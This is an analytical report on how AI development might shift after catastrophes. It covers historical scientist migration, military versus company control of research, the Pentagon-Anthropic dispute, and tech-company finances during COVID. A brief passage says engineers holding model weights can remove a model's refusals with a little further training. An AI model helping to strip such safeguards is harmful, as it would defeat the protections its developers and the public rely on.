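German and Austrian universities dismissed 93 of their 535 academic chemists, and 26 of those dismissed found professional work in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compares American patents in 60 technology classes where the émigrés were active with those in 106 classes where only other German chemists were. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

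Because the émigrés might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway, Moser and her co-authors repeated the comparison using the fields the dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933. The estimated increase was 71%. The estimate is smaller after allowing for trends already under way in each field, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Most of the gain came from Americans who were new to the émigrés' fields. Established inventors did not become more productive. The gain also came slowly, since the émigrés' co-inventors became active mainly after 1940. A country that took in AI researchers would benefit quickly from the researchers' own work, but might wait years for them to train others.

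The Soviet collapse had a less encouraging result. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran identified 12,224 Soviet mathematicians, of whom 1,051 emigrated and 336 went to the United States. Those who reached America were exceptionally good, having published an average of ten more papers each before 1992 than the colleagues who stayed. One of them helped Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years.

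But American mathematicians in the fields where Soviet work was strongest became less productive, and some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. Their lost output roughly equaled what the newcomers produced. The two groups were competing for a limited number of university posts and journal pages.

In AI, compute would be the limited resource. Under the simple research model used earlier, a country that doubled its researchers without adding processors would produce 62% more research if human work had a weight of 0.7, but only 15% more if it had a weight of 0.2. A host country with few processors would therefore gain little from taking in many researchers, and its own staff would have to share their machines with the newcomers.

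The migrants also brought ideas with them. Ganguli (2012), in *Immigration & Ideas*, traced 809 Russian scientists who moved to the United States between 1992 and 2002. She paired their Soviet-era papers with similar papers by scientists who stayed. After a scientist moved, American researchers cited the migrant's old papers slightly more often than the matching ones, but only for a few years. The effect probably understates what AI researchers would bring, because frontier developers keep many of their methods secret, whereas Soviet scientists had published much of their work.

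Most Soviet scientists never emigrated. About nine in ten mathematicians stayed within the old borders, and many scientists in other fields changed jobs. Ganguli cites Russian government estimates that by 1993 the number of researchers had fallen by 35% in higher education and 31% in industrial research, but by less than 7% in the Academy of Sciences. Western grants kept some weapons scientists at home. Even without similar grants, a failing AI power would probably lose more researchers to farming, trade and repair work than to a rival country.

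### Specialists taken by governments

In May 1945 Wernher von Braun and other leaders of Germany's rocket programme surrendered to American troops in Bavaria, having fled south to avoid the Soviets. The Americans also removed parts for about a hundred V-2 rockets from an underground factory before handing the area to the Red Army. Under Operation Paperclip, they brought about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists to the United States over the following years. Officers played down some of the recruits' Nazi records. Several members of the rocket team had arrived without visas, so they later crossed briefly into Mexico and came back as legal immigrants.

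At first, the Soviet Union hired Germans to work in its occupation zone, offering them good pay and rations. On 22 October 1946, soldiers put more than 2,000 specialists on trains to the Soviet Union, with their families. One group of rocket engineers worked on an island in a lake, away from the main Soviet programme, and most had gone home by the mid-1950s. Soviet engineers flew a copy of the V-2 in 1948, moved on to their own designs, and put the first satellite into orbit in 1957.

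The Soviet programme could do without the Germans fairly soon because it had capable rocket engineers of its own. An army with no AI researchers would learn less from captured ones and would struggle to tell whether they were holding back. Training runs can fail for so many innocent reasons that sabotage would be hard to prove. These episodes lack the comparison groups of the economists' studies, so nobody can say how far either country would have got without the Germans it took.

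### What decides the destination

The German dismissals offer the best evidence on why people end up where they do. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,327 Jewish academics who lost their posts. By 1945, 81% had emigrated, compared with 51% of Germany's Jewish population overall. About two-thirds of those who left were in the United States (473) or Britain (246).

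An academic's chance of emigrating from Germany by 1939 rose by five percentage points for every ten extra former colleagues who had left early, and recent colleagues had twice the effect of older ones. The mathematician Richard Courant, who went to Cambridge and then New York, found posts for several others. Academics also tended to follow their colleagues to the same country.

These ties mattered less in the natural sciences, where a foreign university could judge applicants by their publications. Outsiders cannot see much of the best work done by AI researchers at secretive companies, so these researchers may depend more on ties, as humanities scholars did. A recommendation from someone already inside a foreign laboratory would help them a lot.

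Language can keep even a qualified person out of work. Spector's *Emigre Soviet Scientists Remain Jobless In U.S., Despite Experience* describes a mathematician specialising in aerodynamics who still mixed up the English words "hours" and "years" after a year and a half in the country. Language would be less of a problem for AI researchers moving between English-speaking workplaces, but a serious one for most Americans moving to China.

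Governments and employers also turned away good researchers. In the 1930s refugees had to collect affidavits from American relatives and visas from unfriendly consuls. After war broke out, barely a tenth of the Jews on the waiting lists could meet the conditions. Moser and colleagues recount that the chemical company DuPont rejected Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he looked too Jewish. In 1950 American officials revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped the US Army question German engineers. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

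Job offers attract researchers but do not always keep them. Turkey was rebuilding its main university in 1933 and hired many of the dismissed German academics. Fifty-one of the academics in the study by Becker and colleagues worked in Istanbul at some point after 1933, but only 36 were in Turkey at the start of 1945. After safety and food, AI researchers would probably be most attracted by an employer with working processors.

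Nearly all the scientists in these studies who emigrated had a functioning country to go to. The United States was poor in 1933 by later standards, but it had universities, courts, food and peace. After 1991 it was the richest country in the world. In cases B and C, the United States would be one of the countries people were trying to leave.

### Where AI researchers are now

Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, about 42% of the total for the 21 countries it lists. India has 50,460, Germany 48,520, Britain 34,370, Canada 31,450 and France 18,820. The data leave out China and include anyone with a visible record of AI research or invention. Probably only a few thousand people have worked closely on training a frontier model.

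The United States still gains slightly more researchers than it loses. The twelve-month average of arrivals minus departures fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. India had the largest net loss, at 16.9.

MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers at a major AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. In American institutions, people with Chinese first degrees slightly outnumbered those with American ones. China has since shown that it can build strong teams without the researchers who moved to America. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's models had never studied or worked abroad.

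Frontier researchers also live close together. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, Google and Meta are a short drive to the south, and Google DeepMind is in London. In the Princeton simulation, Russia attacks the 30 largest American cities, which include San Francisco and San Jose. Many of the newest data centres are far from such cities, so America could lose a larger share of its AI researchers than of its processors in an attack like this.

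### The four cases

In case A, most AI researchers would have little reason to move. The demand would be for Taiwan's chip engineers, who have the advantages that helped earlier refugees. TSMC already has fabs and experienced Taiwanese staff in Arizona and Japan, so an engineer who got out could join former colleagues at the same company. The American government would be more likely to lose researchers through its own actions. If it treated Chinese-born AI researchers as it treated Qian, it could drive away a large share of its best researchers, and China would have jobs for them. So far, most Chinese-born researchers have stayed despite years of bad relations between the two governments.

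In Case B, researchers would leave America instead of moving there. China would have the most working processors outside the damaged countries, and it could most easily recruit the thousands of researchers in America who already speak Chinese and have family and former classmates in China. Researchers from other countries would more likely try Canada, Switzerland, Singapore or Australia, depending on which had escaped attack and hunger. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich, where some of their staff could keep working with people they know.

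Food shortages need not stop such a small migration. Ten thousand researchers with three relatives each would be 40,000 people, less than 1% of the population of a country of five million. Reaching the host country would be harder, because airports and payment systems might have failed and fuel might have run out. Researchers who were already abroad when the war began could be more useful to their hosts than any who tried to come later.

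A US-China nuclear exchange (case C) would leave many AI researchers with too little hardware. The 20 other countries in Stanford HAI's count have about 303,000 AI authors and inventors, but all countries outside the United States and China combined have less than a fifth of the world's AI compute. Refugees would worsen that shortage, just as the Soviet mathematicians worsened the shortage of university posts. Host countries with a large data centre and too few specialists to use it, such as the United Arab Emirates, would gain the most.

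In case D, closed borders would keep most people in the country they were in. From March 2020, Australia barred nearly all foreign visitors for more than a year and a half, and a deadlier disease would give governments a stronger reason to do the same. A researcher could still work for a foreign employer over the internet while the networks lasted. The countries with the most researchers beforehand would therefore probably still have the most afterwards, unless the disease killed a much larger share of people in some countries than in others.

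Each laboratory could still lose knowledge that nobody wrote down. Suppose training a frontier model takes ten separate skills, nobody on the team has more than one, and deaths are random. The table shows the chance that at least one person with each skill survives.

| Share of staff who die | One person has each skill | Two people have each skill | Three people have each skill |
|---|---|---|---|
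| 5% | 60% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 11% | 66% | 92% |
| 40% | 1% | 17% | 52% |

Large developers have more staff who can take over a lost colleague's work, so a pandemic should do the most harm to small teams. But colleagues share offices and infect each other, so their deaths would come in clusters. This makes the real odds less predictable than they appear in the table.

### If AI does the research

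Where the researchers went might matter less if AI systems took over their work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If that growth continued, a developer could lose many of its staff and still make progress.

The companies themselves describe limits to this. Claude does the work it "leads" under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, also from September, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's agents needed human help in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed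 successfully. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028, but no one can check yet whether it will meet that target.

Even on the generous assumption that the 26% of work in Anthropic's figure needs no human attention, people would still be the bottleneck. A laboratory that lost half its staff would have half its people to do the other 74%, so it would run at about two-thirds of its former speed. It could be slower still if the dead included the few people who choose which experiments to run.

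Partial automation could also make the surviving experts more valuable. If ten people with good AI systems could do the work of a hundred, a country would need to attract only ten, and one team's choice of where to go could decide whether that country had a frontier programme. The team would still need the compute to run those systems, and preferably the closed weights of the best ones.

If AI research were fully automated, it would depend mainly on compute, and where researchers moved would matter much less. Judging by the laboratories' figures, recruiting people would still be worthwhile after a catastrophe in the next year or two, but those figures are a poor guide to whether it would be in the 2030s.

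## Whether militaries, governments or companies would take charge

Companies run nearly all frontier AI development in peacetime, but after a catastrophe, a government facing war or famine might want to direct the work itself or leave it to its military. The choice would affect which countries led AI development afterwards, because a country could waste a large stock of hardware by putting it under people who couldn't use it or whom the engineers refused to work for.

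There are three main arrangements, and most real cases have mixed them.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goals | Who employs the specialists | Who owns the machines | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military direction | Officers | The armed forces, or contractors under their orders | Usually the state | The American atomic bomb project from 1942 |
| Government ownership | Ministers or civilian officials | A state body | The state | Britain's Colossus codebreaking computers |
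| Independent company under contract | The customer for each job, the company for everything else | The company | The company, except for what the customer buys | IBM's work on air defence in the 1950s |

### Who ran wartime computing

In 1943 British codebreakers at Bletchley Park were struggling with a cipher that the German high command used for important messages. Tommy Flowers was an engineer at the Post Office, then a government department that also ran the telephones. He proposed an electronic machine with about 1,600 valves. Some codebreakers doubted that so many valves would work reliably, but the Post Office's research station built it anyway. The first machine, called Colossus, was running at Bletchley Park by February 1944, and there were ten by the end of the war.

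The government then dismantled most of the Colossus machines and kept their existence secret until the 1970s. By most accounts, Flowers later asked the Bank of England for a loan to build a similar machine, and the bank refused because it didn't believe the machine could work. He wasn't allowed to say that he had already built one. Some of the knowledge still spread as people changed jobs. Max Newman, who had led the section that used Colossus, set up a computing laboratory at Manchester University. In 1948 engineers there ran the first program stored in an electronic computer's memory, and the local firm Ferranti was selling a commercial version by 1951.

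The US Army was more open about ENIAC, a computer it paid the University of Pennsylvania to build from 1943. The army wanted to calculate gunners' aiming tables faster, and it left the design to two civilians, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly. They finished too late for the war, and the machine's first large job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. The army showed ENIAC to the press in February 1946, and that summer the university taught its methods to engineers from other institutions. Eckert and Mauchly had already quarrelled with the university over patents and left. The company they founded became part of Remington Rand, which delivered its first UNIVAC computer to the Census Bureau in 1951.

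In the 1950s the US Air Force built SAGE, a network of computers that combined radar reports and guided fighters towards Soviet bombers. The Air Force set the mission, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the system, and IBM manufactured the computers. By the time it was complete in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union had missiles that SAGE couldn't stop. But IBM had earned roughly $500 million from SAGE during the 1950s and learned to mass-produce a new kind of computer memory. It then used the experience to build an airline booking system with American Airlines.

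In all three projects the state chose the problem and what to keep secret, while civilian engineers worked out the solution. The results reached industry sooner in the United States, where engineers could talk about their work and start companies. America also had more customers and money, so secrecy was probably only part of the reason Britain fell behind.

### The wartime research office

The United States organised most of its other war research through the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which President Roosevelt created in 1941. Its head, the engineer Vannevar Bush, reported directly to Roosevelt and could fund projects the armed forces had not requested. Generals and admirals still decided which inventions to mass-produce and how to use them.

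Bush's office signed more than 2,000 contracts with universities and companies, worth about half a billion dollars in total. The researchers stayed on their employers' payrolls, and Bush hired few scientists himself. The contracts covered costs but no profit. Many let a company keep the patents on its inventions as long as the government could use the inventions free of charge. The contracts paid for much of the American work on radar and helped bring penicillin into mass production.

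The atomic bomb project also began under Bush, but the army took it over in 1942, when the project needed enormous factories and tighter secrecy. The army still relied on civilians to do the work. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory under contract, and DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. When Los Alamos ran short of technicians, the army assigned drafted soldiers with scientific training to work there.

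The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that places that received the office's contracts pulled ahead of others in patenting after the war and also gained high-technology firms and jobs. The effect lasted until at least the 1970s. Bush's office chose the strongest laboratories, so some of this success might have come anyway, though Gross and Sampat compared prewar trends to allow for that.

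If the same happened with AI, the companies and cities that got a government's first contracts after a catastrophe might keep their advantage for decades. But the government would need something to pay them with. Bush had the budget of the world's richest country, where enemies had bombed only Hawaii and a few remote places.

### How American presidents have taken over industries

In December 1917, with freight trains backed up across the eastern states, President Wilson took control of the railways under a law Congress had passed the year before. The owners kept their shares and were paid based on the railways' average earnings over three earlier years, and most managers kept working. The government gave the railways back in March 1920, having lost more than a billion dollars on them.

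During the Second World War, Roosevelt's government seized dozens of factories, mines and other businesses, mostly to end labour disputes. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office after he refused to leave. Usually, though, an officer or official took formal charge while the existing managers and workers carried on. That suited a coal mine or a department store, where the aim was to resume normal work, but it would suit an AI company less well if the government wanted a model that the staff were unwilling to build.

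In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three because Congress had not given him that power. He returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

Courts would find it harder to protect a company after a nuclear attack than they did in 1952, when the Supreme Court overturned President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. It ruled in less than two months because judges, lawyers and telephones were all working normally. Hawaii in the Second World War is a closer comparison. The governor declared martial law within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the army ruled the islands for almost three years. It controlled wages, stopped workers in essential jobs from leaving and tried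 civilians in military courts. The Supreme Court ruled those trials unlawful only in February 1946, after the war had ended. An AI company might likewise win its case too late for the ruling to matter.

### The Defense Production Act

The law an American president would probably use first is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates its main powers:

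- The government can put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers. It does this regularly, including for software.
- It can require a company to accept a contract, or decide how the company distributes its materials, services and facilities. In the Korean War it used this power to ration aluminium and copper.
- It can demand information. President Biden used this part in an order, since rescinded, that made AI developers report on their training and safety tests.

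After a catastrophe, a president could use the first power to make a data centre run the army's work before anyone else's. Forcing a developer to build something new would be harder. Rozenshtein, a law professor, points out that government agencies think they can require products a company doesn't normally make, but the act doesn't clearly give them that power. Retraining a model to remove its safety restrictions looks more like making a new product than changing the terms of sale. Courts might also see an order to retrain a model this way as forcing a company to express values it rejects, though the law on that is unsettled.

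The US Defense Production Act no longer lets a president seize a plant, because Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Military Selective Service Act, which governs conscription, does allow it if a company refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Those orders must be for "articles or materials", and nobody has tested whether that includes running an AI model.

Presidents have also stretched the act to serve other purposes. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that both parties now use it to subsidise industries they favour. He writes for the Cato Institute, which opposes most government intervention in business. Rozenshtein gave September 2026 as the act's expiry date, but in October the administration said it would use the act's money to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). Fuel would be one of the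 first things a government tried to control after a nuclear war, and whoever allocated it could decide which data centres ran.

### China's powers over its companies

Chinese leaders face fewer legal obstacles. Once the state has ordered mobilisation, the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets it requisition civilian property, with compensation, and take special control of communications and information networks. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to help the intelligence services.

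The Chinese government also has quieter ways to control companies. Large private companies have Communist Party committees, and in 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and appointed a director. Regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial company founded by Jack Ma, days before it was due in November 2020 and shortly after Ma had criticised them in public. No Chinese court has ever overruled the leadership on a matter like Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

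These powers make it easy to stop a company or change its priorities. They are less useful for replacing its engineers, and companies still train China's best models. A Chinese government that survived a war intact would probably tell Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek what to work on but keep their teams together. This is a guess based on how the government treats them now.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

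The closest recent test of military control over an AI company began in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, required all his department's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract barred using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, terms the Pentagon had originally accepted. On 24 February Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Anthropic did not agree to the change by the end of the week. Rozenshtein thought the act's broad wording slightly favoured the government if it only wanted the restrictions removed from the contract. Senators Warren and Kim objected in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the act for emergencies and national security.

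Lawfare reported that by the Friday the administration had apparently dropped that threat and Hegseth had instead named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and told contractors not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor. It also required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

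Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. A federal judge in California ruled for the company in August, finding that the government had punished it for speaking out. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under the other law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government no longer claimed Anthropic could alter the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The judges wrote that the label under this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

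In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

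Supporters of the Pentagon argue officers can't rely on a supplier that may set conditions during a war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says a company able to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche said operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, saw no evidence of malice and called the supply-risk label "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

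The dispute showed what each side could and couldn't do. The government could cost Anthropic a great deal of money, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend the label, citing the active military conflict. But Hegseth never forced Anthropic to change its model. He could expel the company because, by Rozenshtein's account, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work. Even then, the Pentagon needed months to replace Claude. If a war left the country with a single working developer, expelling it would hurt the military more than the company, and the government would have to bargain with it or use force.

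A government that took the weights might still find that the model refused some tasks. Engineers who have the weights can remove many such refusals with a little further training, so the refusals would probably only delay a government with a few competent specialists.

### Should the government own part of the companies?

Politicians were also debating a slower way for the state to gain control. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on certain large AI companies, which they would pay in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote with them and appoint directors, according to Daily Maverick's *The surprising new socialist inclinations of Big Tech* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the plan includes dividends for the public and money for housing.

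Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* describes talks between American officials and representatives of AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, about the companies voluntarily giving the government shares. The government already owned a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, and the value of that stake had grown from $10 billion to about $50 billion in less than a year. Dolan also warns that state ownership could scare off private investors and leave taxpayers with losses.

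Supporters of government ownership want the public to share in AI profits, and some also want it to have more say over a dangerous technology. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the state should own the companies outright. Altman has said it might be better if AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely as things stood, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that people have called for political control of every major new technology, always in the name of safety, jobs or security.

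In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation has already begun in small steps such as subsidies, export controls, public computing and defence contracts. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, and India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. Kalash favours small government stakes that would leave the companies in control of their work.

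If a government owned shares in an AI company, their voting rights would matter most after a catastrophe. A government with half the votes and several directors could lawfully and quickly replace the chief executive. It would also know where the data centres were and who ran them. A 5% holding without votes would bring in money but no right to give orders. Neither stake would guarantee that engineers came to work or that foreign hosts of the data centres cooperated.

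### Why governments would have the upper hand

After a nuclear attack, an AI company couldn't feed its staff or defend a power station. The armed forces would have fuel stores, trucks, medical units and radios that work without the public network. Their bases are spread across the country, and their members are used to obeying orders in dangerous conditions. A local commander could cut off a data centre's electricity or stop its diesel deliveries, and the company would have no court in which to challenge the decision.

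The five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, so a surviving American government could gain influence over it by dealing with just five companies. The government could also offer engineers guarded housing and army rations, which money might no longer buy. Engineers with hungry children would probably accept without asking many questions about the research programme.

Force can produce good technical work for a while. In the late 1930s and 1940s, the Soviet Union made imprisoned engineers design aircraft. One of them was Andrei Tupolev, whose Tu-2 bomber served in the Second World War. He and his colleagues were already expert designers, and the prison offices kept many of them together.

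### Why a broken government might need the companies more

Taking over a complicated site by force can also go badly. Russian soldiers captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022 and kept the Ukrainian staff at work. Many of them later left or refused to sign contracts with the Russian operator. The plant stopped supplying the grid that September, and its six reactors have been of little use to the Russian army since. Shelling and damaged power lines were important reasons for the shutdown, so the loss of staff doesn't explain it by itself.

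Ukraine's own army had the opposite problem, because it depended on a company it didn't control. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to occupied Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Ukraine had no comparable service and kept using Starlink. The Pentagon later signed a contract with Musk's company, SpaceX, to pay for some of Ukraine's Starlink service.

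AI companies would have similar advantages if their staff survived. Their engineers might be the only people who know how to restart a large cluster, and only a few of them might have the passwords and keys to the model weights. A company with data centres in several countries could move its work to one that still had electricity. Its own government might be unable to stop it, or might have nothing to offer it to stay.

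A standard bargaining model can quantify the balance between a government and a company. Suppose AI work is worth 100 if they cooperate. Without each other, the government could get *g* and the company could get *c*. If they split the gain from cooperation equally, the government gets *g* + (100 − *g* − *c*)/2 and the company gets the rest. The values below are only illustrative.

| Situation | *g* | *c* | Government gets | Company gets |
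|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong government with several developers to choose from | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Broken government, company has powered sites abroad | 10 | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Broken government, company can't leave | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |

The government loses most of its advantage when it has no other developer to turn to, even if the company can't leave. If soldiers could arrest the executives or their families, refusing would be much worse for the company, so it would accept less. Such threats would not raise *g*, however, because the government still couldn't run the system if it drove the engineers away.

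The company would also have to stay united. A chief executive who had lost contact with the staff would have little to bargain with, and a team of 50 engineers who controlled access to its systems might make its own deal with a general, a governor or a foreign state. OpenAI and Anthropic would be more likely than Google to split in this way because they rent their computers.

### What would probably happen in the four cases

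Case A, the war that stops Taiwan's fabs, would leave the American government and courts working. Companies would probably stay independent and do more work under contract. The government might use priority orders to give the military first access to scarce processors, and the record of the wartime research office suggests this could work well. A company that refused the government's terms might lose chips or customers to rivals that accepted them.

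The United States would be much less predictable in case B, after a nuclear exchange with Russia. The military would probably control fuel and movement in the worst-hit areas for some months, regardless of the law. It would need electricity for water pumps, hospitals and its own communications before it could spare any for training models. AI development might stop at many sites while the armed forces used existing models for planning and repairs. China would still have its government and companies, so it could keep a single programme going without first settling who was in charge.

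In case C, with both governments badly damaged, control of a data centre would often pass to whoever governed the place where it stood. A Gulf government with one very large site would have to decide whether to run it through a state company or offer the stranded American team a contract. The contract would probably get better work from the team, because they would know more than any official and could be hard to replace.

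Companies would have the most opportunity to take charge in a pandemic (case D), because most of their property and much of their income could survive while public services ran short of staff. Governments could still close borders, set prices and decide which workers got vaccines or protective equipment first. Their control would depend on whether the police and army lost as large a share of their people as the rest of the population.

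### Signs of who is in charge

Everyday decisions at the data centres would be a more reliable sign of who was taking charge than official announcements, because a damaged government might claim control of sites it couldn't reach.

| What to look for | Military direction | Government ownership | Independent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays and feeds the staff | The armed forces | A ministry or state company | The company, perhaps with government help |
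| Who can dismiss the site manager | A commander | A minister or state-appointed board | The company's chief executive |
| Who holds the keys to the weights | Officers, or specialists under their orders | Officials or a state operator | The company's own security staff |
| Whose work runs first | Targeting, intelligence and supply | Food, health, power and public services | Customers who pay, after any priority orders |
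| What happens to new research | It stays secret | Officials decide | The company sells or publishes it |

Soldiers at a company's gate would alone be weak evidence of a government takeover, because the company might have asked them to guard the site. Better evidence would be who held the keys and could dismiss staff, and what happened if the company refused an order. A company that refused and still received electricity would have some independence. If instead its managers disappeared and the same engineers were at work the next morning, the government would have taken over successfully. In China, the Party's presence inside a company would show little, since it is already there in peacetime. The army paying for the servers or moving the staff would be a better sign.

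A company that still controlled its foreign sites would keep sending them updates and paying their staff. If those sites began taking instructions from local officials, the company would be breaking up.

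## What COVID-19 shows about large technology companies

A pandemic would leave companies' buildings and machines intact, but the companies would also need income to lead AI development. COVID-19 is the only recent evidence on whether they would still have it. The largest technology companies earned far more in 2020 and 2021 than before, and several lost much of that gain in 2022. COVID-19's death rate was much lower than the one in case D.

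### Two good years and a bad one

The figures in the table come from the companies' annual reports and are in billions of dollars for the American companies and billions of yuan for Alibaba and Tencent. Apple's financial year ends in September, Microsoft's in June and Alibaba's in March. Alibaba's 2019 figures are for the year to March 2020.

| Company | Revenue, 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | Net profit, 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
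|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 281 | 470 | 514 | 12 | 33 | −3 |
| Apple | 260 | 366 | 394 | 55 | 95 | 100 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 162 | 258 | 283 | 34 | 76 | 60 |
| Microsoft | 126 | 168 | 198 | 39 | 61 | 73 |
| Meta | 71 | 118 | 117 | 18 | 39 | 23 |
| Alibaba | 510 | 853 | 869 | 149 | 62 | 73 |
| Tencent | 377 | 560 | 555 | 93 | 225 | 188 |

Gains and losses on investments distort some of these profits. Amazon recorded an $11.8 billion gain on its shares in the electric-van maker Rivian in 2021 and a $12.7 billion loss on them in 2022. Its operating income, which excludes these, rose from $14.5 billion in 2019 to $24.9 billion in 2021, then fell to $12.2 billion in 2022. The cloud division, AWS, had an operating income of $22.8 billion in 2022, so the rest of the company had an operating loss of more than $10 billion.

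Amazon built and hired for demand that did not last. Its capital spending rose from about $13 billion in 2019 to $55 billion in 2021, and its workforce doubled from 798,000 to 1.6 million, according to company figures in Wolf Street's *Despite 4 Years of Mass-Layoffs at Alphabet & Amazon, Headcount Rose*. Meta also doubled its staff, while Microsoft and Google grew by more than half. Michigan Public (2023) reported that these four companies then cut at least 51,000 jobs within weeks. Apple had hired more cautiously, and Fortune (2023) reported that February that it had not made mass layoffs.

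The cuts were small compared with the earlier hiring. fDi Intelligence found that the ten technology companies with the largest layoffs had added about 875,000 jobs since 2019 and cut roughly 90,000.

Share prices swung more than sales did. The five American companies in the table were worth $4.9 trillion at the end of 2019 and $7.5 trillion a year later, according to DePaul University's *How Big Tech Got Even Bigger*. The New Statesman reported that their shares recovered from the March 2020 crash by mid-April, while the rest of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, took until November. With Netflix, the five made up more than a quarter of the index's value that year.

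Their combined value peaked at about $10 trillion around the end of 2021, then fell to about $6.2 trillion in 2022 as interest rates rose and growth slowed. That was still 25% more than at the end of 2019, but the whole index had risen 19% over the same three years, so the companies had lost most of their gain relative to the market.

### China's campaign against its platforms

Alibaba and Tencent also benefited from the move online, but the Chinese government cracked down on them during the pandemic. In November 2020, days after stopping the share listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant, regulators published draft competition rules. Chinese internet companies lost $260 billion of market value in two days, according to Fortune (2020). The following April, the competition authority fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan. The Conversation described the fine as the end of big tech's romance with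 the state, though it was only about an eighth of Alibaba's annual profit.

Investors feared much more than fines. Fortune (2021) reported that by July 2021 China's technology giants had lost $823 billion in market value from their February peaks. Alibaba had lost more than $400 billion since the previous October, according to a Reuters count published in Daily Sabah (2021).

Beijing also made the platforms share the cost of the pandemic. In February 2022 it had food-delivery companies cut the fees they charged restaurants. Gulf News quoted Goldman Sachs analysts who saw this as a way to make rich private companies help small businesses hurt by lockdowns.

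The campaign hurt share prices sooner than sales. Alibaba's revenue still grew by 19% in the year to March 2022, then almost stopped growing as lockdowns continued, the economy weakened and competitors took customers. Nobody has clearly separated the effects of these causes. Still, the Chinese case shows that a company's gains from a pandemic can depend on whether its government lets it keep them.

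### Why the companies gained

People stuck at home shopped, worked and entertained themselves online, and most technology staff could do their jobs remotely. Governments supported household incomes while interest rates stayed near zero. Power grids kept running, and ports and chip factories recovered from most closures within weeks, although long delays followed.

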